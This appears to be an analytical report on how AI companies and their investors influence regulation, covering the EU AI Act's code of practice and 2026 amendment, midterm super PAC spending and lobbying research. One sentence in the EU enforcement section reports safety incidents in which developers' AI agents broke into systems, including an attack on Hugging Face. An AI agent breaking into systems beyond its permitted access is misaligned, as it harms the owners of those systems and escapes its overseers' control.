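The code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that signatories can show they comply with the Act by following the code, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than other companies. The first 26 signatories included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral, according to Euronews (2025). The Commission's list later shrank to 21 companies, including those five and Anthropic. No Chinese developer was among the early signatories, according to TechInformed.

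The Act's duties were about to apply whether or not a company signed the code, and signing was the easiest way to show compliance, so it isn't strong evidence that a company likes the code.

xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and accused the rest of the code of "overreach". It therefore has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright.

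Meta refused to sign the code at all. On 18 July 2025 Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act, as TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook* reports. Kaplan also said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". By refusing, Meta gave up the legal certainty that signatories receive, so it probably did find the code burdensome. But it still has to obey the Act. Kaplan's first objection is odd, because a company worried about legal uncertainty would normally want the document that reduces it. His objection that the code requires more than the law does is more convincing, and a company that holds this view can try to comply with the Act on its own at lower cost.

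### The amendment of 2026

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a "Digital Omnibus", a package of changes to the EU's technology laws that included a delay to the AI Act's high-risk rules. Parliament and the Council agreed on the AI part in May 2026. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before many of the high-risk rules were due to apply.

The table shows the main changes in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

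| Subject | Original Act | After the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | Duties from 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | From 2 August 2027 | From 2 August 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content | From 2 August 2026 | Four more months for systems already on the market |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must ensure a sufficient level | Companies must support training but need not guarantee any level |
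| Industrial machinery | The Act's high-risk rules apply directly | Similar requirements will come through the law on machinery |
| Sexual images | No specific ban | Bans systems that make child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of people without their consent |

The official reason for the delay is that technical standards and national regulators were not ready, so compliance would have cost more than expected. This is a fair reason, since companies can't follow standards that haven't been written. But companies help write those standards, and they have less reason to finish them on time if late standards delay the rules. This incentive isn't evidence that any company slowed the work on purpose.

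The delay will matter for longer than 16 months in some cases. A company that starts selling a hiring tool to private employers in November 2027 can keep selling it after the new requirements take effect, without meeting them, until it significantly changes the design. Most AI products change often, which limits the advantage, but a company that can finish a product early has a good reason to do so.

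Most of the amendment's benefit goes to companies that make or use high-risk systems, while job and loan applicants wait longer for protection. Makers of general-purpose models gained much less because the amendment did not postpone their duties. The Commission's power to enforce those duties began on 2 August 2026, as scheduled.

### The Observatory's case and the industry's replies

Corporate Europe Observatory argues that the industry "captured" the making of the Act. By its count, 78% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with corporate interests. *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, a Social Europe article by the Observatory's Bram Vranken, gave a figure of 86% before the year ended. Either figure is about twice the business share of the 2020 consultation responses that Tallberg and colleagues studied. This rough comparison suggests that companies get meetings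 much more easily than other groups do.

Vranken is both a campaigner and a researcher, and his article calls for limits on technology companies' lobbying like those on tobacco companies. The Observatory therefore has a reason to choose the most damaging examples. But much of its evidence consists of lobbying papers and official records, which others can check.

It is harder to show that access changed the law. *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026), by the Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, compares the Commission's 2025 proposals with what companies had asked for. The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026) examines eight changes and finds that seven closely matched industry positions. For example, the trade association DigitalEurope wanted data without names to stop counting as personal data for a recipient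 who can't identify anyone, and the Commission proposed something very similar.

But the seven-out-of-eight figure doesn't show what share of its requests the industry won. If companies had made 100 requests and the Commission had adopted only those seven, a study that started from the Commission's text would find the same matches. Many of the examples also concern data protection, not the AI Act. The analysis attributes one of the changes mainly to insurers rather than technology companies. It reports that the digital industry's spending on EU lobbying rose from €113 million to €151 million in two years, but that total covers lobbying on every digital law.

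The industry has said little in public about these claims. Another Observatory report, on addictive features in social media, drew more response: nine companies and trade associations rejected its claims when the Business and Human Rights Centre invited them to reply. On the AI Act, the companies' best reply is their original argument that risk depends on how AI is used. They can also argue that governments had their own reasons to agree, since French and German ministers wanted successful AI companies at home.

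The evidence of influence is strongest for December 2023, because Aleph Alpha's papers and the German government took the same position and the final deal moved towards it. Calling the law "captured" would still be an overstatement, because it regulates the models Aleph Alpha wanted left unregulated. Its penalties are also far larger than those in US state laws. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can restrict a model's access to the market and fine its maker up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million, while California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation.

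The Commission soon had a chance to use these powers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents such as break-ins by their agents. The Act's duties mainly concern models that companies put on the European market, so the Commission may have to decide whether those duties also cover models that developers are still testing. The long argument over makers and users doesn't help much with this question, because OpenAI was both the maker and the user of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

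## Election spending by AI companies and their investors

In the United States, companies and investors can also try to influence AI laws by spending on elections. AI-focused super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 midterms, according to White's *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (2026). That was about 2% of the $3.69 billion that all outside groups spent on congressional races, according to Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed*. Most of the AI money came from two networks that wanted opposite laws.

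### How the money moves

Since the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision in 2010, companies and rich individuals have spent heavily on elections through super PACs and nonprofits, as Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) explains. A super PAC must report its donors and its spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). A nonprofit can pay for political work, or give to a super PAC, without naming its own donors, and critics call this "dark money". For example, if an investor gives $10 million to a nonprofit that passes it on to a super PAC, the super PAC's filing shows the nonprofit's name and not the investor's.

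In the largest AI political networks, a lead committee gives money to one affiliate that backs Democrats and another that backs Republicans. In the second quarter of 2026, for example, Leading the Future transferred $10 million to each of its two affiliates, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Money passed on this way appears in the filings as a donation, then a transfer, then ad spending. White, in *Tech Influence Watch*, therefore warns readers not to add together the totals for contributions, PAC receipts and spending.

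Filings can also obscure where the money ends up. Leading the Future's affiliates paid more than $30 million to newly created Delaware companies for services including advertising and consulting, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Campaign Legal Center complained to the FEC in May that these payments hid the real suppliers. Leading the Future has said its tactics are legal. The FEC has not ruled on the complaint because it had too few commissioners to act.

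### How spending deters other lawmakers

Suppose 20 legislators are thinking of sponsoring strict AI bills, and a super PAC has $8 million to spend against one of them. None of the 20 knows who the target will be, so some may decide not to sponsor a bill. The super PAC can therefore influence all 20 with enough money for one race. If the threat works well enough, the super PAC doesn't need to spend anything, so its filings may reveal the least about deterrence when the effect is strongest.

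AI investors set out to copy the success of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto’s Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes Fairshake's method as building a huge fund, punishing candidates who favour rules the industry dislikes, and rewarding allies in both parties. Crypto groups spent $40.1 million on Ohio's 2024 Senate race. Senator Sherrod Brown lost, and Fairshake claimed credit.

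A threat like this depends on a reputation for winning. Crypto groups spent $64 million to stop Brown when he ran again in 2026, but he won. White (2026) argues in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that lawmakers now have much less reason to fear Fairshake.

### The networks and their donors

**Leading the Future**, a super PAC network started in August 2025, supports light regulation and one national AI law that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million in 2025. Other donors include Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, and the AI search company Perplexity. The network's affiliate Think Big backs Democrats, and its affiliate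 American Mission backs Republicans.

Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, according to a news report on the website of the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. The Texas Tribune (2026) put the amount at just over $50 million for the same period. The larger figure may include pledges or money held by a nonprofit affiliate, but the group also has a reason to report a high figure, because it wants legislators to think it has a lot to spend.

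**Meta** has its own committees and has focused on state politics. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* lists one for Texas races and one for Illinois, with $1.9 million in spending, and two dormant committees holding $45 million and $20 million. Even unspent, that money could worry a California legislator about to introduce an AI bill.

**Public First** supports stricter AI rules. It began a few months after Leading the Future, which it was set up to counter. Its central organisation is a nonprofit, Public First Action, which works with three super PACs, including Jobs and Democracy, which backs Democrats, and Defending Our Values, which backs Republicans. Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million in February 2026 and had given $40 million by November, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026). Anthropic said it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines" while so much money went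 to opponents of regulation (WYSU, 2026).

Public First Action also received $30 million from donors it has not named, which is legal but awkward for a group that wants AI developers to disclose more.

Several smaller groups also spent money. Alliance for a Better Future promotes AI and backs Republicans. You Can Push Back, funded by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen, supports AI regulation. Guardrails Alliance also supports regulation and is funded by AI workers and by unions of teachers and professors. Its spending is hard to classify as industry spending, although some of its donors work for the companies it wants regulated.

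### Company money and executives' money

The $25 million that OpenAI president Greg Brockman gave to Leading the Future came from him and his wife. News reports on the super PAC's donors name Perplexity as a corporate donor, but not OpenAI. Headlines about an "OpenAI super PAC" therefore overstate the company's involvement, although the gift is some evidence of what OpenAI's leaders want.

The distinction between OpenAI and the super PAC Leading the Future matters because they didn't always agree in public. Six months after OpenAI praised New York's RAISE Act, Leading the Future was spending millions to keep the act's sponsor out of Congress. Critics can read this as OpenAI praising a law while its president, Greg Brockman, paid to punish the law's author. It could also be that Brockman and his colleagues disagreed. According to Stan, Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was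 clearly not working, but his comment was about results and doesn't show which reading is right.

Anthropic gave far more than its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who personally gave $1 million to a super PAC (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*). Anthropic gave its money on the condition that Public First Action not use it on elections, so the gift is weaker evidence than it first appeared that Anthropic was trying to choose members of Congress.

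The condition has limited practical effect, though. Suppose a nonprofit has $30 million of unrestricted money and plans to split it evenly between policy campaigns and elections. If Anthropic then gives it $20 million for policy campaigns alone, the nonprofit can spend that on policy and move all $30 million to elections. This would double its election budget while still meeting the condition. Nobody outside Public First Action can tell to what extent this happened.

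Counting an executive's political spending as the company's can be misleading. Elon Musk spent $446 million on the midterms, according to *Elon Blew Half a Billion Dollars on Nothing* (Steinhorn, 2026). Attributing that to xAI would make it by far the biggest election spender in the AI industry, but Musk has many other companies and political causes.

### New York's 12th district

Alex Bores, the state legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, ran in the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress in June 2026. The two networks spent $21.3 million for or against him, according to Sledge. That was about 40% of everything they spent on primaries.

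Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores. Public First appears to have spent about $13 million supporting him, though Stan puts the figure at about $15 million. Other groups that favour stricter rules brought the total on Bores's side to $19 million, according to Fortune (2026). That is more than twice what Leading the Future spent.

Political Bytes (2026) found that the networks' primary advertisements in New York, Texas and North Carolina concentrated on subjects such as immigration and health care, and that few were about AI. This makes sense if the goal was to win votes, since attacking a candidate for regulating AI might have helped him. The result is therefore weak evidence of what voters thought of the RAISE Act, although legislators knew why the networks had spent the money.

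Bores came a close second in a field of five to Micah Lasher, who got 39% of the vote. Leading the Future spent $8.1 million, but the seat still went to a supporter of strict AI rules. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and promised much the same AI policies as Bores.

Both sides had reason to be unhappy. According to a news report republished by Encode AI, an advocacy group that favours regulation, Leading the Future's spokespeople were unusually quiet about the win, and one person familiar with its strategy said it was unlikely to attack another candidate in that way. *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (Axios, 2026) reported Encode's argument that the attacks lifted Bores from single digits in the polls. *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* (Piper, 2026) made a similar argument the day before the vote. The attacks may have made him famous, but $19 million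 of support could have done that too.

The spending for Bores may affect legislators' willingness to sponsor AI safety bills more than the spending against him does. Fairshake's targets in 2024 had no rich industry faction on their side. A legislator who sponsors such a bill now knows that Leading the Future might spend $8 million against them, that others might spend twice as much in their favour, and that Bores lost despite the support he received.

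### Why so little went to contested general elections

A week before the November election, Sledge calculated that 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. The share was low mainly because the two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, mostly close ones, and about $8.5 million on general elections. Even if all of the $8.5 million had gone to contested seats, the share would have been only 14%.

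Spending on primaries makes sense because few people vote in them, so each dollar reaches a larger share of the electorate. In a one-party district like Manhattan's, the primary also effectively decides who goes to Congress.

But that doesn't explain why Leading the Future held back $34 million in October. By then it had spent $7.4 million on general elections, about 31% of it on competitive races. Observers told Sledge that the networks had underestimated how much people disliked data centres and feared for their jobs. In a poll of three Midwestern states, about three-quarters of likely voters said support from an AI super PAC would make them less likely to back a candidate. Guardrails Alliance paid for the poll, and people are bad at predicting how learning of such support would affect them. Still, a candidate in a close race could reasonably have asked Leading the Future to stay away.

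### The November results

Democrats won control of Congress and flipped more than 40 House seats. Among candidates in competitive general elections, Leading the Future spent the most to support Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". Estimates of the network's spending on Graham range from $3.2 million in federal filings to $4.8 million in press reports.

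Groups that want stricter rules spent more overall. According to Gage, federal filings up to 6 November show that they spent $44.4 million, while groups that want lighter rules spent $27.9 million. The combined $72.3 million is a little below White's total of $79 million, probably because the two trackers count different groups.

Public First says that it spent over $63 million and that 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won. The filings show less spending than that for all pro-regulation groups combined, so at least $18.6 million must have gone to things those filings don't count, perhaps state races or the nonprofit's issue advertising.

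#### Why win rates mislead

A super PAC can improve its win rate by supporting candidates who would win anyway. Think Big, for example, spent more than $700,000 supporting Dan Koh in a Massachusetts primary where he led by 15 to 20 points. Such spending may earn a future lawmaker's gratitude, but it doesn't show that the super PAC can change the outcome of an election.

Fairshake told a newsletter that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or 92%. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) separated the races by how close they were expected to be. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races, or 56%. About half of Fairshake's money went to candidates who lost.

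The table applies the same test to the AI groups. It uses White's list of competitive general elections, those rated as toss-ups or leaning to one side by the Cook Political Report, an election forecaster. A race counts if the group spent on it at any stage, including the primary. The late results come from Gage.

| Group | Competitive races | Its side won |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | South Carolina Senate, Montana 1st, North Carolina 1st | 0 of 3 |
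| Alliance for a Better Future | Maine, Michigan, Iowa and Kansas Senate | 0 of 4 |
| Public First | Colorado 8th, Nebraska Senate, Alabama 2nd | 2 of 3 |
| Guardrails Alliance | Ohio Senate, Montana 1st, North Carolina 1st, Arizona 1st, California 34th | 5 of 5 |

Counting North Carolina as a loss for Leading the Future is slightly harsh, because its $509,000 helped Laurie Buckhout win her primary before she lost the general election. Public First's record depends on which races count as competitive. Gage names six more of its candidates, three of whom won. One of the winners was Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53 and ran in safely Democratic San Francisco. Excluding him and adding the other five gives Public First four wins in eight races.

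Even these records mostly reflect which party a group supported. In all but two of the races in the table, and in Public First's other five races outside San Francisco, a Democrat beat a Republican. The exceptions were Nebraska, where Pete Ricketts, a Republican whom Public First had helped in his primary, beat an independent, and California's 34th district, where Jimmy Gomez, a Democrat, lost. Apart from Ricketts, Public First's Democrats won and its Republicans lost, as one would expect if its money had made no difference. Guardrails Alliance has the best record, but four of its five targets were Republicans in a very bad year for Republicans. Gomez's defeat is the only one that the national swing can't easily explain.

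The losses among Republicans could hurt Public First more than its win rate suggests. It wants both parties to support AI safety, and in July it announced a $15 million project to win over conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). A Democratic Congress would need Republican votes to override a veto by President Trump, and several of the Republicans who might have voted that way lost.

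#### How the networks explain the results

Public First called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". That fairly describes Leading the Future's record in close races, but Public First can't fairly claim to have caused it, since most of the Republicans Public First backed lost in the same Democratic wave. Voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, which suggests that the industry would have done badly whatever the super PACs did.

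Leading the Future says that it planned for several elections and that 2028 will be the better test. Its wins in November came mostly in safe seats, where it spent most of the roughly $10 million it put into general elections. It has just over $20 million left.

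## How much industry pressure changes the law

Leading the Future's side lost all three of the close general elections it spent on. Industry lobbyists did better in the legislatures, where several AI bills became much weaker after companies objected to them. But the effect of lobbying is harder to judge than an election result, because nobody can see what legislators would have passed without it.

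### Why a weakened bill is weak evidence of influence

Suppose a state senator introduces an AI bill with a maximum penalty of $10 million. Technology companies lobby against it, and the governor signs a version with a penalty of $1 million. The $9 million reduction could misstate the effect of the lobbying in at least three ways.

The governor may have agreed with the companies all along, as Jared Polis partly did about Colorado's AI Act. If the governor in the example would never have signed a penalty above $2 million, lobbying explains at most $1 million of the cut.

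The senator may also have asked for more than they expected to get, since sponsors know they will have to give something up. A senator who hoped for $2 million has lost little by ending up with $1 million. But the companies' lobbyists will want to tell their clients about a 90% cut, and the bill's supporters may want to blame the lobbyists for it, so both sides have a reason to exaggerate the industry's influence.

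Sponsors can also soften a bill in advance, which makes the industry look less influential than it is. Perhaps the senator wanted a penalty of $20 million but wrote $10 million to avoid a fight. The companies would then have halved the penalty before sending a letter. If nobody else wanted a lower penalty, their total effect would be $19 million. The public record is the same in every version, so it is equally consistent with an effect of $1 million and one of $19 million.

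### What studies of other industries have found

Influence is easier to study in federal agencies than in legislatures, because an agency usually publishes its draft rule, the comments it receives and the final rule. Yackee and Yackee (2006) analysed almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001. They found that business commenters had an important influence on the final rules and that other commenters did not. Business influence was also greater when businesses made up a larger share of the commenters.

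Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied a later stage, when the White House budget office reviews a rule. Among more than 1,500 regulations, a rule was more likely to change when only business groups lobbied the office, but not when only public interest groups did.

This difference suggests that officials don't just respond to whoever lobbies them, but it doesn't show that they favour business unfairly. A rule that only businesses lobby about may be technical, and the companies may be pointing out a mistake in it.

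Influence also seems to depend on who else is paying attention. Susan Webb Yackee's *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations* (2006) studied 40 rules and 1,444 comments from interest groups, and found that the groups had less influence when Congress was watching. Attention from the president made no such difference. AI now gets a lot of attention from Congress, which should limit what companies can win on the main questions, though probably less on details such as a definition in the middle of a long bill.

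More recent research casts doubt on how much public comments change rules. Tran and colleagues describe a study by Love of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. When agencies cited a public comment, they left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time. Agencies often cite comments they reject, especially those from well-resourced groups, apparently so that their decisions will survive a lawsuit. An agency's discussion of a company's comment therefore doesn't show that the company influenced the rule.

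#### Experiments on legislators

Randomly assigning which legislators hear from a lobbyist would deal with the problem of officials who already agreed, because those who hear from one would be no more sympathetic, on average, than those who don't. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, in *The Limits of Lobbying* (2023), ran four field experiments with three lobbyists in two state legislatures. They found no evidence that the lobbyists' expertise changed legislators' positions, which they measured in two ways from public records.

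Three lobbyists are not many, but an AI company may not need to change any legislator's position on a bill. If the sponsor agrees to raise the bill's computing threshold, the same legislators can still vote for it, and the company may no longer have to comply.

Lobbyists can also have an effect by helping legislators who are already on their side. Hall and Miler argue that when members of Congress challenge agencies' decisions, lobbyists "subsidize" the effort. Legislators have little time and few experts, so they do more when someone else does part of the work. This complicates the case of the governor who already agreed, because an official can sincerely share a company's view of a bill and still need the company's lawyers to write the amendment.

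*Lobbying and Democracy* (2025), which covers the environment, health care, immigration and trade, finds that lobbyists mostly talk to people who are likely to agree with them. Conservative groups, for example, were more likely to lobby members of Congress from conservative districts. The paper uses campaign contributions as a stand-in for lobbying contacts. It estimates that lobbying had a modest effect on votes and moved members slightly closer to opinion in their districts.

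That result may not carry over to AI. Large majorities in both parties want safety rules, so a company that lobbies against such rules is more likely to be asking legislators to go against their voters' wishes. The study also measured votes, so it would not have detected changes to a bill's wording.

### Research on AI companies

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews with AI policy experts from January and February 2024. The experts included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, four of them in Europe. The researchers did not contact anyone working for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

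One definition of regulatory capture is a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. Both parts are necessary, so a good law that companies helped to write is not capture. This definition is broader than Stigler's theory, in which industries seek regulation for their own benefit, because it also includes companies that lobby for weak rules or none.

The definition is sensible but hard to apply, because people disagree about what the public interest is. The experts named 14 goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, much more often than innovation, fairness or any of the others. Someone who cares most about preventing harm could see a mild law as capture, while someone who cares most about innovation could see the same law as a success.

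The interviewer showed the experts a list of ways in which companies influence policy and asked which mattered most.

| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, for example by offering a company's own practices as the model for a law | 15 |
| Direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Controlling what information officials get | 9 |
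| Officials' respect for executives' expertise and status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |

Most of the experts did not think companies had captured US policy on general-purpose AI, though many worried about how much influence companies had. They mostly feared weak rules. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one of those said the idea of a regulatory barrier to entry "just simply doesn't apply" when training a model costs a billion dollars.

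These numbers measure what informed people believed, not how much any channel changed a law. Some are also out of date. In early 2024, before the AI super PACs started, few of the experts thought donations mattered.

#### Safety research as an argument against rules

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, look more closely at how companies set the agenda. They use legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between avoiding a law and changing it. A company might avoid privacy law by training a model on synthetic data, which arguably isn't personal information. It might change a future law by citing its own safety tests as a reason for legislators to hold back.

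Yew and Judge's best example is the word "nascent". In 2023 OpenAI told the US government that methods for evaluating AI risks were nascent and that officials should help to develop them. In 2024 Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote about SB 1047 that the immaturity of the science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yet the companies use these evaluations in their own safety policies to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Yew and Judge think companies benefit from treating the tests as good enough to justify self-regulation but too immature to write into law.

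A company can have good reason to support evaluations but oppose writing them into law, since it can replace a bad test next month while a legislature might need years. In 2026 Anthropic also asked for mandatory outside evaluations, which it would be unlikely to do if it had praised evaluations only to avoid a law. Google better fits the argument that companies praise evaluations to avoid laws, because it objected to the Massachusetts proposal on the grounds that there were no agreed testing standards.

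Yew and Judge's method shows how a company could use safety research to influence a law, but it can't show how often this has worked. They don't claim that the safety measures are useless or that companies adopted them in bad faith.

Yew and Judge describe one case with a result. Google asked the EU to make clear that the AI Act did not cover open-source software, and they write that the EU ultimately granted the exemption. But the final Act still covers open-source systems that are high-risk, fall under its bans, or have to meet certain transparency rules. Google got part of what it wanted, and others were probably asking for the exemption too.

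### Comparing bills with lobbying letters

Researchers can get a better idea of how much industry pressure changes a law by comparing its successive drafts with what companies asked for. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl did this for the EU's Digital Omnibus. One of their examples, on the public database of high-risk AI systems, illustrates the method.

1. **Find the request.** DigitalEurope, a trade association, wanted the EU to abolish mandatory registration and the databases themselves. Another association, Dot Europe, asked for less. It wanted an exemption for companies that could give concrete reasons why their systems posed no significant risk.
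2. **Find the earlier clause.** The AI Act lets a company decide for itself that a system in a high-risk category isn't really high-risk. In return, Article 49(2) required the company to register the system.
3. **Find the later clause.** The Commission proposed deleting Article 49(2). This would have given Dot Europe its exemption but DigitalEurope only part of what it wanted.
4. **Find out who else asked.** The two groups name only the trade associations in this case, which makes industry influence more plausible.

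The fourth step can change the conclusion. The Omnibus would also let companies refuse some requests from people to see their own data, and Google had lobbied the German government for a change to the same clause. But the German government had itself pressed the Commission on this point. Google may have persuaded the German government, which then persuaded the Commission, or German officials may have reached the same view on their own.

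Google's wording doesn't closely match the Commission's either. Google wanted companies to be able to refuse a request that would take "a disproportionate effort". The Commission's test was whether the person was abusing the right for some purpose other than protecting their data. An honest request can take a great deal of effort, so Google's wording would have allowed refusals that the Commission's did not.

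A comparison like this can show that a company asked for a change before it happened, and how much of its request it got. Shared unusual wording is stronger evidence, because two people rarely come up with the same odd phrase independently. But no comparison can show what officials would have written without the letter.

#### California's law on training data

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces California's AB 2013 from its introduction in January 2024. The bill requires generative AI developers to publish information about their training data.

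The first revisions made the bill stricter by adding requirements about personal information and dataset statistics. Opponents then complained about vague definitions, technical feasibility and trade secrets. A committee changed "a description" of the data to "a high-level summary". Later amendments let developers give a range for the number of data points, limited the bill to generative AI, and put the duty only on a system's original developer.

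Most of these changes followed objections that they helped to address, which is decent evidence that the opponents had an effect. How large that effect seems depends on which version of the bill the final law is compared with. The law looks weak next to the strictest version, but less so next to the January draft, which required less information in some respects. Shen and colleagues mostly describe the opponents as a group, so their account doesn't show which companies won which changes.

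Shen and colleagues conclude that the law secures too little disclosure to achieve its original aim and provides no way to enforce it. OpenAI and Google have each published a short, vague statement. Anthropic's is more detailed, but Shen and colleagues think none of the three is specific enough to protect personal data or copyright.

xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it would force the company to reveal trade secrets and that it didn't make clear how the information would help consumers. The second complaint has some force, partly because of the earlier amendments. A high-level summary is less useful to consumers than a description, so a concession to opponents made the law easier to attack afterwards.

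### Scoring companies

Some groups try to rate each company's overall record. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute published an indicator that covers seven developers' records on the EU's AI Act, state bills and preemption. It is useful as a list, but turning it into a score would be risky.

- For the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu, every entry reads "No publicly available information found". A company that lobbied only in private would get the same entry as one that never lobbied.
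- It describes Meta as opposing New York's RAISE Act through affiliated groups, but describes Google only as having ties to groups that opposed it. The evidence is of the same kind for both companies.
- Elon Musk's post in favour of SB 1047 counts as xAI's position.
- It lists Anthropic as opposed to preemption. By October 2026 Anthropic was circulating a bill that would have overridden several kinds of state law.

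At least eight of the indicator's links also include a tag showing that someone found the page through ChatGPT. The sources may be good, but a chatbot is more likely to find a position reported in the news than one stated in a letter to a committee.

Even with perfect information, the result depends on the scoring method. Suppose a developer, Alder, has endorsed four AI bills. Three were modest, and Alder praised them after they passed. It endorsed the fourth, a somewhat stronger bill, shortly before the final vote. Its rival, Birch, has endorsed only one bill, but it was strict and Birch endorsed it before the first committee hearing.

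In the table, each endorsement's score is the bill's strength, rated from 1 to 5, multiplied by a factor for timing: 1 for early support, 0.5 for late support and 0.1 for support after passage. If each endorsement instead counts as one point, Alder wins by four to one.

| Endorsements | Strength | Timing | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder: three modest bills | 1 each | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Alder: one stronger bill | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
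| Birch: one strict bill | 5 | 1 | 5.0 |

Birch now scores 5 and Alder 1.3. This seems fairer, since praising the three modest bills required almost no sacrifice from Alder. But the new ranking depends on someone's judgement of the bills. A critic who thinks the strict bill was so badly drafted that it would have achieved very little might rate it 1, which would put Alder ahead again, by 1.3 to 1. People who study AI disagree about how much such bills would achieve, including whether laws like SB 53 do much to reduce the risk of a catastrophe. A scorecard should therefore publish its ratings of the bills as well as of the companies, so that readers can substitute their own.

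### Capture, bargaining or expertise

People who look at the same history of weakened bills explain it in very different ways.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, call regulatory capture an emergency. They identified 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances in 100 news articles, often alongside claims that regulation stifles innovation. They acknowledge that the study doesn't measure the extent of capture. Their categories are also very broad. One of the most common covers violations and contentious interpretations of existing law, but a company can break copyright law, for example, without influencing a regulator.

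The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* cites SB 1047, which companies fought hard even though the bill was narrow and they had encouraged the government to rely on their expertise. Dickinson is much more sceptical of regulation but also worries about lawmakers' dependence on the dominant companies.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) disputes part of this, arguing that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors, and that a central AI regulator would also face pressure from doctors, lawyers, teachers and others whose work AI threatens. This is a fair reply to the idea that companies want strict rules, but not to the fear that they will get weak ones. Several of the richest companies lobbied for the moratorium on state AI laws, and its defeat is a better reply to that fear.

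A second explanation is ordinary bargaining. Companies look after their own interests, mostly say what they believe, and drop their opposition in return for changes. Legislators accept the changes because they would rather have a weaker law than none.

The third is that companies know things legislators don't, and bills become narrower because the first drafts contained mistakes.

All three explanations can be true of the same bill, so testing them clause by clause makes more sense. One test is to show a proposed change to independent experts without telling them who suggested it. If most of them would adopt it, expertise is a good explanation. The exclusion of spreadsheets from California's AB 1018 would probably pass, since a state water agency had raised the problem. The 90% cut in the RAISE Act's penalties would be harder to explain this way, because choosing the size of a fine doesn't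 require an understanding of AI models.

If bargaining is the explanation, companies should win more when they have a credible chance of defeating a bill, and they should stop fighting once they get what they asked for. The deal between OpenAI and Common Sense Media fits this explanation well, since each side's ballot measure could have defeated the other's. Anthropic's conduct on SB 1047 fits less well, because legislators made many of the changes it wanted and it still didn't formally support the bill.

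If companies have captured a legislature, they will get their way more often than less powerful groups with equally good arguments and an equal ability to block the bill. Haeder and Yackee's finding about business and public interest groups suggests this pattern, but they didn't study AI. A legislature could test for it directly by having staff assess suggestions without the senders' names, then checking whether the sponsors' final choices favoured the large companies.

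Most of these tests need records that don't exist. Butler and Miller (2022), in *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?*, used data from Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin because few legislatures systematically publish organisations' lobbying on each bill. Even those records wouldn't show the minimum a sponsor would privately accept, or a bill that a legislator was too nervous to introduce. Dated drafts and the accompanying letters and meeting notes would help, most of all in New York, where the governor negotiated the rewrite of the RAISE Act in private.
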